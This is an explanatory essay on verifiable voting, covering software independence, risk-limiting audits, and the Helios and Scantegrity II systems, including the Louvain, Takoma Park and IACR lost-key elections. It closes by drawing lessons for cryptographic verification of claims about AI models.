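# Verifiable voting, election observers and risk-limiting audits: what their adoption suggests for cryptographic verification of AI

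## How an election result can be checked, and why this matters for AI

Verifiable voting is the study and practice of holding elections whose results people can check without trusting election officials or voting-machine makers. It combines cryptography and statistics with the much older practice of poll watching. *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Ali and Murray, 2016) traces the cryptographic part to 1981, when the American cryptographer David Chaum suggested that encryption could secure an election. Researchers now propose using several of the same tools to check claims about AI models.

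### Convincing the loser without exposing the voter

An election settles who governs only if the losing side's voters accept the result. The think tank R Street (2021) calls their willingness to do so "losers' consent" and treats it as a precondition of a free democratic system. A correct count is therefore not enough. Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) argue in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* that the count must come with evidence that convinces even people who don't trust the officials, the equipment or the other voters.

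Evidence would be easy to supply if votes were public. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014), a pamphlet for non-specialists, begins with a list that shows every voter's name beside their vote. Each voter can check their own line and anyone can count the votes, so nobody needs to trust the election authority. Replacing the names with pseudonyms adds some privacy, but a voter can still tell a vote buyer which pseudonym is theirs. The authority can also cheat by giving the same pseudonym to two people who are likely to vote alike. Both find the vote they expect, and the authority can use the spare line for an invented vote.

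Ballots are secret to protect voters from coercion. *A short introduction to secrecy and verifiability for elections* (2017) quotes James Mill on the voter in the power of a rich man, where "the opulent man informs him how he must vote." Political parties once printed their own ballot papers, whose size and style revealed how a person voted. Keeler and Smyth (2026), in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, date the modern remedy to the Australian colonies in 1856, which introduced uniform papers that voters mark alone in a booth. This protection is stronger than ordinary confidentiality, because voters must be unable to prove how they voted even if they want to. A bank can send customers statements so that they can report errors, but an election authority cannot send voters a record of how they voted, because a vote buyer would ask to see it.

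### Paperless machines and software independence

In the United States this conflict became acute after 2002. Problems counting Florida's ballots in the 2000 presidential election had led Congress to pass the Help America Vote Act. According to the MIT Election Lab, federal grants under the Act helped states replace punch-card and lever machines with electronic ones. On one type, the direct-recording electronic machine (DRE), the voter touches a screen and the software stores the vote in memory. If the machine prints nothing, the voter never sees the record that officials will count, and a recount can only read the same memory again. Rivest (2008) concluded in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* that such records cannot be meaningfully audited.

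Rivest also found the proposed substitutes weak. Officials can run test votes through a machine on election day, but malicious code may work correctly during tests, especially if an accomplice can signal to it that a real election is under way. Officials might also confirm that a machine runs the certified version of its software, though Rivest noted that the machines of the time did not allow even this. The certified version may still contain errors, and finding every error in a large program is practically impossible. Rivest's maxim was to verify the election results rather than the voting system.

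Rivest and Wack (2006) formalised that maxim as software independence in a draft, *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*. They call a system software-independent when a software fault that nobody has noticed still cannot alter the election outcome in a way that nobody could detect. The software may still fail, as long as the failure leaves a trace outside it. As a test, Rivest suggested imagining that an adversary could secretly replace all the software, and asking whether they could then change the winner without fear of detection. They could with a paperless DRE, but with paper ballots and an optical scanner they would risk being caught by a count of the paper. A paper record also avoids the problem with the bank statement, because the voter inspects it and then leaves it in the ballot box.

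A hand count of paper ballots can correct a wrong result as well as expose it, a property Rivest called strong software independence. He thought that most of the cryptographic systems proposed at the time also met this standard. Nine years later, Bernhard and colleagues, including Rivest, were more cautious and listed recovery from a failed check among the open problems.

Security researchers found serious flaws in DREs, and many parts of the country went back to paper. By the 2016 presidential election, about three quarters of American voters used systems that produced a paper record they could inspect, according to Bernhard and colleagues. By 2026, Louisiana was the only state still using DREs without such a record.

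Software independence makes a check possible but doesn't ensure that anyone carries it out. Rivest stated explicitly that a scanner with paper ballots qualifies even if nobody ever looks at the paper. In *Evidence-Based Elections*, Stark and Wagner (2012) therefore argued that officials should also produce affirmative evidence that the reported outcome reflects how people voted. They proposed combining a software-independent system with two audits. The first, a compliance audit, examines seals, custody logs and ballot totals to establish that the paper is complete, and the second checks the count itself. The compliance audit comes first because a careful count of the wrong ballots can't confirm the outcome. American practice in 2016 fell well short of this standard. Bernhard and colleagues found that no state had adequate laws for keeping the paper trail intact, and that laws in some states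 made it hard even for candidates to have the paper examined.

### Who checks, and what they must still trust

The oldest way to check an election is to have people watch it. Observers from parties, civic groups or foreign missions watch officials hand one ballot paper to each eligible voter, see each voter put one paper in the box, and follow the count. Some also do an independent parallel count from the results posted at polling stations. Anyone who can see and count can do this work without knowing any theory. But observers can vouch only for what they watched. Most voters vote, go home and hear the result, with "no eyes on the process", as Benaloh and colleagues put it. They have to trust the observers, and trust that nothing went wrong where no observer was present.

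A statistical audit checks the result after the vote. Officials draw paper ballots at random, ideally in public, and compare them by hand with the reported result. In a risk-limiting audit, they continue until the sample gives strong evidence for the reported outcome or they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit lets a wrong outcome stand, so an audit with a 10 per cent limit has at least a 90 per cent chance of correcting a wrong outcome. It is easy to misread this limit as the chance that the announced winner lost. The audit removes the need to trust the scanner, but it still depends on the paper ballots being complete and on officials following the procedure honestly, which most citizens will not be there to see.

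Cryptographic proofs let voters check their own votes and let anyone check the count, from home and after the election. People still have to trust that the mathematical assumptions behind the encryption hold and that enough voters actually check. Ali and Murray report that in trials only a very small percentage did. The checks also require trusting software, but Benaloh and colleagues argue that voters can choose whose checking program to use, or write one, and that a single program that finds a specific, confirmable error is enough to overturn a tally. Their argument is reasonable for people who can judge such programs, but everyone else has to rely on an expert they choose.

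### The cryptographer's tools

With public-key encryption, the election authority publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a vote, and keeps secret a second key, which is needed to decrypt it. Each encryption mixes in fresh random numbers, so that two votes for the same candidate look different once encrypted. Otherwise, someone could encrypt each candidate's name and compare the results with the ballots on display. Homomorphic encryption also allows encrypted votes to be added up, so the authority can reveal the total without decrypting any single vote.

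A single person holding the decryption key could read every vote, so cryptographers split the key into shares held by several people, called trustees. Keeler and Smyth give the example of five trustees, any three of whom can decrypt, so that two corrupt ones learn nothing. It makes sense to choose trustees who distrust each other, such as members of rival parties. If enough trustees did collude, they could break the secrecy of the ballot, but they could not alter the total undetected, because they have to publish a proof with it.

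That proof is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend shows you the balls, hides them behind their back, swaps them or not, and shows them to you again. You then say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right ten times in a row would be 1 in 1,024. After ten correct answers, the friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red. Election trustees similarly prove that the announced total matches the encrypted ballots without revealing what any ballot says.

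A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret, so that its owner can reveal the secret later but not change it. For example, someone might seal a forecast of a football score in an envelope and give it to a friend before kick-off, so that the friend cannot read the forecast and the forecaster cannot change it. A digital commitment can be very short even when the secret is very large.

These checks all rely on a bulletin board, a public list of encrypted votes and proofs. Entries can be added but never removed, and everyone must see the same list. If the authority could show one version to a voter and another to the auditors, the voter's check would be worthless.

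### Three checks on one vote

Together, these tools provide end-to-end verifiability, which means voters can check their own votes and anyone can check the count, without trusting the software or the officials. The checks establish whether each vote was cast as intended, recorded as cast and tallied as recorded.

When a voter called Alice picks a candidate, the machine encrypts her choice. She cannot read the encrypted ballot, so the machine may have encrypted a vote for somebody else without her knowing. A common remedy is the cast-or-challenge check, in which Alice may either cast the encrypted ballot or make the machine open it to show that it encrypted her choice honestly. Opening a ballot reveals the vote, so an opened ballot cannot count, and she starts again with a fresh one. Only some voters need to challenge. If a machine falsifies one ballot in a hundred and 300 voters challenge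 at random, the chance that none of them catches a falsified ballot is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. This calculation does not hold if something reveals in advance which voters will challenge.

For the recorded-as-cast check, Alice takes home a receipt that identifies her encrypted ballot and looks for that ballot on the bulletin board. The receipt does not show her choice, so it is useless to a vote buyer. Finally, anyone can run a program on the whole board to check the proof that the total matches the ballots listed there.

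Alice may also find a fault and be unable to prove it. If she says that she chose one candidate and the machine encrypted another, officials can answer that she is mistaken or lying, and nobody else was in the booth. A voting system needs dispute resolution, a way to decide who is right when a voter reports a failure and officials deny it. Online commerce settles such disputes with digital signatures, but Bernhard and colleagues point out that a person in a polling booth cannot compute or check a signature unaided. Benaloh and colleagues suggest having test voters cast dummy votes in public, where witnesses may watch and even film them.

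### From votes to models

Cryptographic verification of AI means proving a fact about a model, or about the training run that produced it, without revealing the model. A company that sells access to a model usually runs it on its own computers, and the customer sees only the answers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that the company could serve a smaller model than the one it advertises. To rule this out, the company can publish a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, and attach to each answer a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it. The customer can check the proof in seconds, though producing it takes far more computation. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, extend the idea to proofs that a developer trained a model on a particular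 dataset with a particular method. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers a use with higher stakes, in which the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty without giving up their secrets. Voting also has to reconcile secrecy with public proof. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, linked the two through a general theory of systems that release some facts and withhold the rest, with the secret ballot as an ancient example. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applied the theory to AI.

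Cryptographic verification is several decades older in voting than in AI, and its adoption in voting has been uneven. Most public elections have kept paper ballots and human observers, and some have added statistical audits, while cryptographic systems have been adopted in private organisations and in some internet voting. The cause might be cost, law, what voters can understand, or that paper was already in use and worked well enough. It is not yet established which of these explains the uneven adoption, or whether the same obstacle applies to proofs about AI models.

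## Helios: encrypted online voting for organisations

Helios is a free web-based voting system that lets any group hold a secret-ballot election and lets outsiders check the result. Ben Adida, then at Harvard University, released it in 2008. Earlier end-to-end verifiable systems needed special equipment and voters who came in person, so few people had used one. In *Helios* (2008), Adida aimed the system at student governments, clubs and online communities, whose members need a secret ballot but are unlikely to face bribes or threats. Members of an online community can't watch a ballot box, and publishing the source code wouldn't help them because they can't tell which software the server is running. Adida concluded that cryptographic proofs were their only way to check a result.

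In the first version of Helios, the server shuffled the encrypted votes and decrypted each one. Only the server held the key, so voters had to trust it to keep their votes secret. *Electing a University President using Open-Audit Voting* (Adida, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2009) describes version 2.0, which uses homomorphic encryption to add up the votes and divides the key among several trustees.

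### From the browser to the bulletin board

Suppose Alice receives an email with a link to a Helios election. Her browser downloads the ballot and the election's public key, then needs no connection until she casts her vote. After she ticks a candidate, the browser encrypts her choice on her computer and displays a fingerprint, a short code computed from the encrypted ballot. The fingerprint acts as a commitment, because a different ballot would have a different fingerprint.

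Alice now reaches the cast-or-challenge check, which Helios takes from an earlier design by the cryptographer Josh Benaloh. If she challenges, the browser reveals the random numbers it used. She passes them to a checking program, which repeats the encryption and compares the fingerprints. Someone other than the organisers can provide this program. Harvard and the École Normale Supérieure de Cachan in France each hosted one for the first large Helios election. After each challenge, the browser encrypts her choice again with fresh random numbers, and she can challenge as often as she likes.

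If Alice casts the ballot instead, the browser erases her choice and the random numbers before asking her to log in. Because the login comes last, the software has little information about who is preparing a ballot, and even people who are not eligible to vote can test it. Adida acknowledged that a corrupt server could get round this protection by asking for the login first, which voters might not notice, or by recognising voters from their internet addresses.

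The server posts the encrypted ballot on the bulletin board beside Alice's name or an alias and emails her the fingerprint so she can look it up.

### Adding the votes without opening them

Helios uses ElGamal encryption, illustrated here with small numbers. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23, so 4 × 18 = 72 becomes 3. The base number, 4, is public. The secret key is 3, and the public key is 4³ = 64, which becomes 18. Real elections use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to calculate the secret key from such a public key on an ordinary computer.

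A vote v is 1 if it is for the candidate and 0 otherwise. To encrypt it, the browser picks a random number r and computes the pair (4^r, 4^v × 18^r). The factor 18^r masks the vote, and 4^r lets the holder of the secret key remove the mask.

| Voter | Vote | Random number | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 2 | 4² = 16 | 4 × 18² = 8 |
| Bob | 0 | 5 | 4⁵ = 12 | 1 × 18⁵ = 3 |
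| Carol | 1 | 3 | 4³ = 18 | 4 × 18³ = 6 |
| Product | | | 6 | 6 |

Anyone can multiply together the first parts of the three encrypted votes, then do the same with the second parts, to get (6, 6). Multiplying powers of 4 adds their exponents, so this pair encrypts the total, 1 + 0 + 1.

To decrypt it, the key holder raises the first part, 6, to the power of the secret key, 3. This gives 216, which leaves 9, the combined mask. Dividing the second part, also 6, by 9 removes the mask. In this arithmetic, dividing by 9 means multiplying by 18, because 9 × 18 = 162, which leaves 1. So the key holder computes 6 × 18 = 108, which leaves 16. Since 16 = 4², the candidate has two votes, and the key holder has found this total without decrypting any individual ballot.

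The same addition would let Bob cheat by encrypting a 5, which would give the candidate five votes. His browser must therefore attach a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden value is 0 or 1. The proof has two halves, one for each value, and the browser must answer a numerical challenge in each. Someone who can pick a challenge in advance can fake the answer to it. The rules fix only the sum of the two challenges, so the browser can pick one and fake that half, but it can't fake the other. Anyone checking the proof sees two valid halves and can't tell which one is fake. If there are several candidates, the browser encrypts a 0 or 1 for each and proves that the voter has not chosen too many.

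Now suppose that three trustees hold shares of the key, 2, 5 and 7, instead of one person holding all of it. The shares add up to 14, which works the same as the original key, 3, because the powers of 4 repeat every eleven steps. Each trustee publishes 4 raised to their share, which gives 16, 12 and 8. The product of these numbers leaves a remainder of 18, the same public key as before. After voting ends, each trustee raises the combined first part, 6, to their share and publishes the result. The results are 13, 2 and 3, and their product, 78, leaves a remainder of 9, which is the mask. The trustees can then decrypt the total without ever putting the whole key together.

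A trustee who published a wrong number would change the total, so each must prove that theirs is right. The trustee with share 5 must show that the same secret exponent turns 4 into 12 and 6 into 2. The trustee picks a random number, say 4, and publishes 4⁴ = 3 and 6⁴ = 8. If the challenge is 2, the answer is 4 + 2 × 5 = 14. Anyone can then check that 4¹⁴ equals 3 × 12² (both leave 18) and that 6¹⁴ equals 8 × 2² (both leave 9). The random number keeps the answer from revealing the share. A trustee who published a wrong number could pass both checks for at most one possible challenge. Helios computes the challenge from the published numbers, so the trustee can't choose it.

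An auditor can check all this without knowing any secret, by downloading the bulletin board, checking the proof on every ballot, repeating the multiplication and checking the trustees' proofs. But only Alice can tell whether the ballot listed for her is the one she cast. Adida noted that organisers can make an election verifiable but must rely on voters for this part of the verification.

### The chance of catching a cheating machine

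Only challenges can reveal that a browser encrypted the wrong candidate. Suppose a corrupt program falsifies k ballots and a share c of voters challenge. The program has to commit to each ballot before the voter decides whether to challenge it, so a falsified ballot goes unchallenged with probability 1 − c. If voters decide independently, all k go unchallenged with probability (1 − c)^k. If 2 per cent of voters challenge and 150 ballots are falsified, that probability is 0.98^150, or about 5 per cent.

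The formula does not include the size of the electorate, so a small share of challengers is enough in a large election where an attacker must change many votes. The same share gives little protection when the result is very close, because an attacker who needs to change only two votes would escape detection 96 per cent of the time.

The formula also assumes that every challenge of a falsified ballot exposes the fraud. For that to happen, the voter has to run an honest checker, notice that the result is wrong, report it and be believed. If only one challenger in ten did all of this, the effective share would fall from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the probability that 150 falsified ballots would all go undetected would be about 74 per cent. Adida and colleagues point out that a purpose-written virus could change a vote and disguise every check made on the same computer, so a careful voter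 needs a second device. Even if that device shows the wrong vote, officials can answer that the voter ticked the wrong box.

### Louvain and later users

The Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium used Helios 2.0 to elect its president in March 2009. Of about 25,000 eligible students and staff, 5,000 registered and nearly 4,000 voted in each of two rounds. The university weighted votes by voter category because it had twenty times as many students as faculty members. In the first round, the leading candidate missed an absolute majority by fewer than two weighted votes. People accepted this outcome quickly, without a recount, because an independent company had confirmed the count with its own program. The same candidate clearly won the second round.

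After each round, the organisers froze the bulletin board, digitally signed a receipt for every ballot and set aside a day for voters to check their ballots. About 30 per cent of voters checked, far more than the very small percentages that Ali and Murray found in trials of verifiable voting. Only seven voters complained across the two rounds. Some had missed the vote and hoped to vote late, some were curious about the procedure, and some had mixed up their receipts.

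Adida and colleagues had expected more trouble, since many people assumed that a right to complain would swamp officials with false claims. They concluded that signed receipts prevented this, because a voter with a real grievance could prove it and officials could ask everyone else for evidence. This is encouraging for dispute resolution, though the receipts can show only whether the server kept the ballot it received, not what the browser encrypted. No complaint at Louvain involved that second question.

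Running the election also took a lot of work. The organisers held a test election with nearly 3,000 participants, gave public demonstrations and set up polling stations with working computers, although more than 97 per cent of voters used their own computers. The help desk still opened about 120 tickets, most often for lost passwords. Adida and colleagues judged the election a success but warned that installing the software is not enough to make an election run smoothly.

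Many organisations have used Helios since, among them student bodies, universities and professional societies. *Helios*, a set of undated course slides from the Greek university NTUA, gives a total of two million votes. In October 2026, the open-source software project OpenTelemetry used Helios to elect its governance committee. That election had a single trustee, who held the key and could have read every ballot, as in the first version of Helios.

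Helios suits ballots on which voters tick names. Ranked ballots are much harder for it to handle, because the number of possible orderings grows very fast with the number of candidates. *Complex Elections via Threshold (Fully) Homomorphic Encryption*, by Bonte, Nicolas and Smart, reports that a voter's computer needs 7 seconds to prepare a Helios ballot ranking four choices and 273 seconds for one ranking six.

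### Voters in the laboratory

Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues (2014), in *Usability of Voter Verifiable, End-to-end Voting Systems*, tested how well ordinary people could use verifiable voting systems without Louvain's preparation. They asked 37 adults in Houston, Texas, to vote with Helios and two paper-based verifiable systems, Prêt à Voter and Scantegrity II. Each ballot had 21 races and six propositions, and participants received a list of whom to vote for.

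Across the three systems, participants cast only 58 per cent of their ballots, whereas several conventional methods that the same laboratory had tested earlier had a completion rate of 100 per cent. Many participants who failed to cast a ballot believed that they had voted. Helios counts an encrypted ballot only after the voter logs in and casts it, so a voter who stopped after encrypting the ballot had not voted. Of the 37 Helios ballots that participants filled in, only one contained a wrong choice.

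Participants had more trouble checking their votes than casting them. Although the researchers had told everyone beforehand that they would have to verify their vote, only 16 of the 37 (43 per cent) took any step to do so with Helios. Only eight of those 16 had recorded the fingerprint that identifies their ballot on the bulletin board. On a standard questionnaire, participants rated Helios as acceptable for voting but not for verifying. Acemyan and colleagues partly blamed Helios's failure to tell voters, after they had cast their ballot, how they could check it.

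These figures probably overstate the difficulty for a university or a club, where the ballot may hold one question and voters can phone a help desk. But the participants rated their own computer skills highly, at 8.2 out of 10 on average. The study also left out the cast-or-challenge check, which requires more of voters than looking up a fingerprint. Its results therefore give no reason to expect even the 2 per cent of competent challengers in the calculation above.

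### Ballot secrecy, now and later

Helios 2.0 had a flaw that let one voter learn how another had voted. Cortier and Smyth's *Attacking and fixing Helios* showed that an attacker could copy someone's encrypted ballot from the bulletin board and cast it as their own, without knowing what it contained. If Alice, Bob and Mallory are the only voters and Mallory copies Alice's ballot, the candidate who receives at least two votes must be Alice's choice. In a larger election, several people would have to copy the same ballot to change the total noticeably. Cortier and Smyth carried out the attack in a mock election and judged it a real threat in a setting like French legislative elections.

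The fix is for the server to reject any ballot that repeats encrypted values already on the board. Cortier and Kremer (2012), in *D4.3 Results on a real life case study*, presented a mathematical proof that the corrected version keeps ballots secret. Researchers found the flaw because the design was public, but only two years after Louvain had used the system to elect a president.

A second threat to secrecy can't be repaired in this way. Anyone can download and keep the encrypted ballots, which is what makes the count checkable, but the ballots stay secret only as long as the encryption holds. In the small example, anybody can find the secret key by trying powers of 4 until one of them gives 18. At full size this search is infeasible for an ordinary computer, but a large enough quantum computer could solve the problem with Shor's algorithm. Keeler and Smyth therefore class ElGamal ballots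 as vulnerable. Anyone who recovered the key could read every ballot in the archive without help from any trustee, and deleting the original website would not remove the copies.

A later break would not undo the result, because auditors checked the count while forging the proofs was still infeasible. It would instead harm the voters, perhaps decades afterwards. Election organisers could move to newer encryption based on lattices, but this would protect only future ballots. Keeler and Smyth knew of no comparable quantum attack on lattice-based encryption in February 2026, though Anthropic published one on certain structured lattices that November.

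Louvain added a different safeguard by listing voters on the bulletin board under aliases, each made of the letters "ER" and six digits. The university kept the list linking names to aliases confidential, so someone who broke the encryption would learn the vote cast under an alias but would still need the list to identify the voter. The aliases also weakened the public check, because outsiders could not tell whether each one belonged to a real voter and had to rely on the election commission to confirm it.

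### The cryptographers who lost a key

A lost key, not an attack, caused the best-known failure of a Helios election. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main scholarly society for cryptography, has long elected its leaders with Helios. In 2025 its members voted from 17 October to 16 November to elect three directors and four officers. The three members of the election committee served as trustees, and the result could be decrypted only with the shares of all three. Two of them uploaded their parts of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his key, so the result could not be decrypted.

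The IACR announced on 21 November that it could not obtain the result. In a statement reproduced in Gutmann's *When your security is too secure* (2025), it called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Nobody could reconstruct the missing share without breaking the encryption. According to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, the IACR voided the election and began a new one the same day, with the same candidates and electoral roll, which ran until 20 December. Yung resigned as trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him. The IACR also promised written procedures for trustees and changed the rule so that any two of the three keys would be enough.

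The old rule guarded against trustees colluding to secretly read individual ballots. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater danger than locking themselves out. If decryption takes t of n trustees, the result is lost once n − t + 1 keys are gone. Raising t makes collusion harder but loss more likely. The last column of this table assumes, for illustration, that each trustee independently has a 2 per cent chance of losing their key.

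| Keys needed | Trustees who must collude to read ballots | Lost keys that block the result | Chance of a blocked result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 5.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.008% |

Adding trustees can reduce the risks of both collusion and lost keys. If any three of five trustees can decrypt the votes, secretly reading ballots takes as many colluders as when all three of three are needed, and the election survives two lost keys. However, the organisers have to find five competent people who are unlikely to conspire. There is still a case for a high threshold, because everyone notices a lost key and the organisers can repeat the vote, whereas trustees who secretly read ballots may leave no trace. But rerunning a society's board election takes a month, and rerunning a public election would be a far greater burden. A key failure has already disrupted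 online voting in the Swiss city of Basel.

Adida and colleagues had taken the same risk at Louvain, where they also required every trustee's key because they found a threshold scheme tricky to implement securely. They gave backup copies of the keys to a notary. The trustees came from groups such as students and administrative staff, and most could not judge cryptographic software. Outside experts therefore inspected the code and supervised a meeting where the trustees generated their keys on laptops without hard disks or working wireless cards.

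In *Every Vote Counts*, Hao, Kreeger and colleagues (2014) objected that these measures had made it much harder to tell whom voters were trusting. Secrecy was meant to rest on several independent trustees, but in practice it also rested on the experts and on a notary who held a copy of every key. Hao and colleagues proposed a system with no trustees. A reader's comment under Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes Adida telling the *New York Times*, about the IACR's failure, that even leading cryptographers find looking after secret keys the hardest part of such a vote.

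### Adida's view of public elections

Adida never offered Helios for government elections. The first version had a "Coerce Me!" button, which opened a draft in the voter's email program containing proof of how they had voted. The voter could still cast that ballot afterwards. The button was meant to show that somebody voting at home can always reveal their choice to a person standing behind them. Version 2.0 did nothing to remove this risk of coercion, and Adida and colleagues wrote that they did not endorse it for large, high-stakes government elections, where someone might well write a virus to change votes.

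He did hope that small elections would create demand for verifiable voting in larger ones. He told Harvard Magazine (*Online voting system Helios offers prototype for transparent, secure elections*) that people would not be "clamoring for it" until they had seen its power somewhere like a condominium association or a place of worship.

For public elections, he later turned to paper. He founded and directs VotingWorks, a nonprofit that makes equipment for paper ballots and software for risk-limiting audits. According to *Can publicly viewable software code help restore faith in voting machines?* (Levine, 2025), it was the first company to seek American federal certification for a voting system whose code anyone can read. Paper addresses both dangers that kept Helios out of public elections, because voters mark their ballots alone in a booth and a virus can't change the ink.

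## Scantegrity II in Takoma Park: verifiable paper ballots in a city election

Scantegrity II adds a cryptographic check to an ordinary paper ballot. Its designers, including David Chaum and Ronald Rivest, meant it for polling places that already count ballots with optical scanners. Takoma Park, Maryland, used it in November 2009 to elect a mayor and six council members. In *Scantegrity II Municipal Election at Takoma Park*, Carback, Chaum and colleagues call this the first binding government election to combine end-to-end verifiability with ballot privacy. Because it uses paper ballots, Scantegrity II avoids the risks of coercion and viruses that kept Helios out of public elections.

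The team had tried two earlier designs. *Engineering Practical End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Carback, 2010) describes the first, Punchscan, as a ballot of two overlaid sheets. Each sheet carried the same letters in its own random order, and the voter's mark landed on both, so neither sheet alone revealed the vote. Graduate students at the University of Ottawa voted with Punchscan in 2007, but nobody could recount its ballots by hand. The second design, Scantegrity, put visible codes beside the candidates on a normal ballot. A dishonest voter could read the code of a candidate they had not chosen and claim that the website should have listed it, and officials then had to find the paper ballot to settle the dispute. Scantegrity II therefore prints the codes in invisible ink.

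### What the voter does

Alice receives a paper ballot with an oval beside each candidate. She fills in an oval with a special pen, which darkens the oval and reveals a three-digit confirmation code inside it. If she wants to check her vote later, she copies the code and the ballot's serial number onto a card to take home. She then feeds the ballot into the scanner.

After the election, Alice enters her serial number on the website, which serves as the bulletin board, and checks whether it lists her code. The software picks new random codes for every ballot, so a vote buyer can't learn her vote from her card. In Takoma Park, voters had about seventy hours after the polls closed to complain.

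### Opening half of each link

The officials still have to prove that they turned the codes into the right totals. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol vote for their favourite tree, as residents did in a trial election in April 2009, and the choices are oak and maple. Each of the three ballots has two codes, so there are six codes. Before the election, the software links each code to a numbered slot in random order, and links each slot to a tree.

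| Ballot | Code | Slot | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 417 | 4 | Oak |
| Alice | 902 | 1 | Maple |
| Bob | 058 | 6 | Oak |
| Bob | 336 | 3 | Maple |
| Carol | 771 | 2 | Oak |
| Carol | 264 | 5 | Maple |

The officials keep this table secret but publish commitments to it. They commit separately to the left half of each link (code to slot) and the right half (slot to tree), so that they can later open one half without the other.

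Alice marks oak, Bob maple and Carol oak. When the polls close, the officials publish the three codes the voters revealed (417, 336 and 771), the slots in use (2, 3 and 4) and the total (two votes for oak and one for maple). After they have published these, a random draw decides which half of the table they must open.

Alice's vote stays secret whichever half they open. If they open the left half, everyone can see that Alice's code leads to slot 4, but not which tree slot 4 stands for. If they open the right half, everyone can see that slots 2 and 4 stand for oak and slot 3 for maple, and can confirm the total, but nobody can tell which ballot led to which slot.

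Suppose a corrupt official wants to change Alice's vote from oak to maple. Changing her code on the website is risky because she may look it up. The official could instead publish slot 1 in place of slot 4, but the left half would show that 417 leads to slot 4. Or the official could publish the correct slots and count slot 4 as a vote for maple, but the right half would show that it stands for oak. The official has to choose one of these lies before the draw, so auditors have an even chance of exposing it.

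The first Scantegrity made a separate draw for every entry. Each altered entry independently had a 50% chance of being exposed, so the chance that ten altered votes would all escape detection was 1 in 1,024. But separate draws leak information about how people voted. If the officials open the left half for slot 4 and the right half for slots 2 and 3, everyone learns that slots 2 and 3 hold one oak and one maple. Since oak has two votes in total, Alice, whose code leads to slot 4, must have chosen oak.

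*Scantegrity II* (Chaum, Carback and colleagues, 2009) removed this leak by opening the same half for the whole table. With a single table, an official who alters votes then has a one-half chance of being caught, however many he alters, so the software makes many tables, each in a different random order. For Takoma Park it made 40 for each contest, and auditors checked 20. A false total would have had a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of escaping all 20 checks. The software used in Takoma Park came from Punchscan and shuffled the positions of the marks instead of the codes, but officials opened one half or the other in the same way.

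Officials must not be able to predict or rig the draw. The team used the closing prices of the stocks in the Dow Jones index, which anyone can look up afterwards. This was slightly awkward because exchanges sometimes correct closing prices later.

The tables cannot reveal a misprinted ballot. If the printer swapped Alice's two codes, she would mark oak, see 902 and find 902 on the website, while the system counted a vote for maple. To catch such errors, voters and observers can pick blank ballots at random, fill in every oval and later compare the codes with those on the website. This print audit serves the same purpose as the cast-or-challenge check in Helios, and the audited ballots likewise can't count as votes.

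### Evidence for a complaint

A Helios voter who says that the browser encrypted the wrong choice has no evidence, whereas a Scantegrity II voter can use the code as evidence. Suppose the website lists 902 for Alice's ballot, but she says she saw 417. The officials open their commitments to the codes on that ballot. If 417 is one of them, Alice almost certainly learned it by marking the oval containing it, and the website is wrong.

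If the website is right and Alice is lying to discredit the election, she has to name a valid code that she never saw. With three random digits, her chance of guessing a particular hidden code should be 1 in 1,000. In Takoma Park it was about 1 in 360, because the team made a programming error when it switched from codes with letters to digits only, and found it after printing had begun. Officials could still have told a real fault from a campaign of false complaints. A hundred liars would have had about a 24 per cent chance of guessing even one code correctly, so several valid codes would have pointed to a real problem.

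A dishonest voter could also copy the codes from a ballot, hand it back as spoiled and later complain that the website had left it out. Poll workers guard against this by listing the serial numbers of spoiled ballots.

### The 2009 election

Takoma Park, which borders Washington, D.C., had about 17,000 residents. They were unusually well educated, and about 32 per cent of those over 25 held a graduate, professional or doctoral degree. The city's Board of Elections approached the Scantegrity team in February 2008, about 20 months before the vote. Under their agreement, the researchers supplied equipment, software, training assistance and technical support, the city supplied election workers and materials, and neither paid the other. The city's costs are therefore a poor guide to what another city would have to pay.

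Voters in the April trial took about eight minutes each, mainly because scanning was slow, so the team redesigned the scanning station, among other changes. In November, two observers timed 93 voters, who took 167 seconds on average from receiving a ballot to leaving the scanner. Twelve poll workers ran the polling place, and several researchers stayed in the building in case of trouble. Printing was the hardest part. The team's six inkjet printers broke down so often that they delayed the work by about a day and a half.

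Four city officials served as trustees, and any two of them could produce the count. The team warned them that two of them could also collude to learn which codes belonged to which candidates. If the trustees had lost too many passwords, the city could still have counted the paper ballots by hand. The IACR had no such fallback when a trustee lost a key in 2025.

Turnout was 1,728, or 15.8 per cent of registered voters. The Board of Elections had asked for three outside auditors. Ben Adida, the creator of Helios, and Filip Zagórski, a Polish cryptographer, each wrote a program to check the published data, and both confirmed the tally within a week. Lillie Coney of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, carried out the print audit on about fifty ballots and found no wrong codes. A sample of that size would probably catch widespread misprints but could easily miss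 rare ones. If 5 per cent of the ballots had been faulty, she would have had about an 8 per cent chance of finding none of them. If 1 per cent had been faulty, that chance would have been about 61 per cent.

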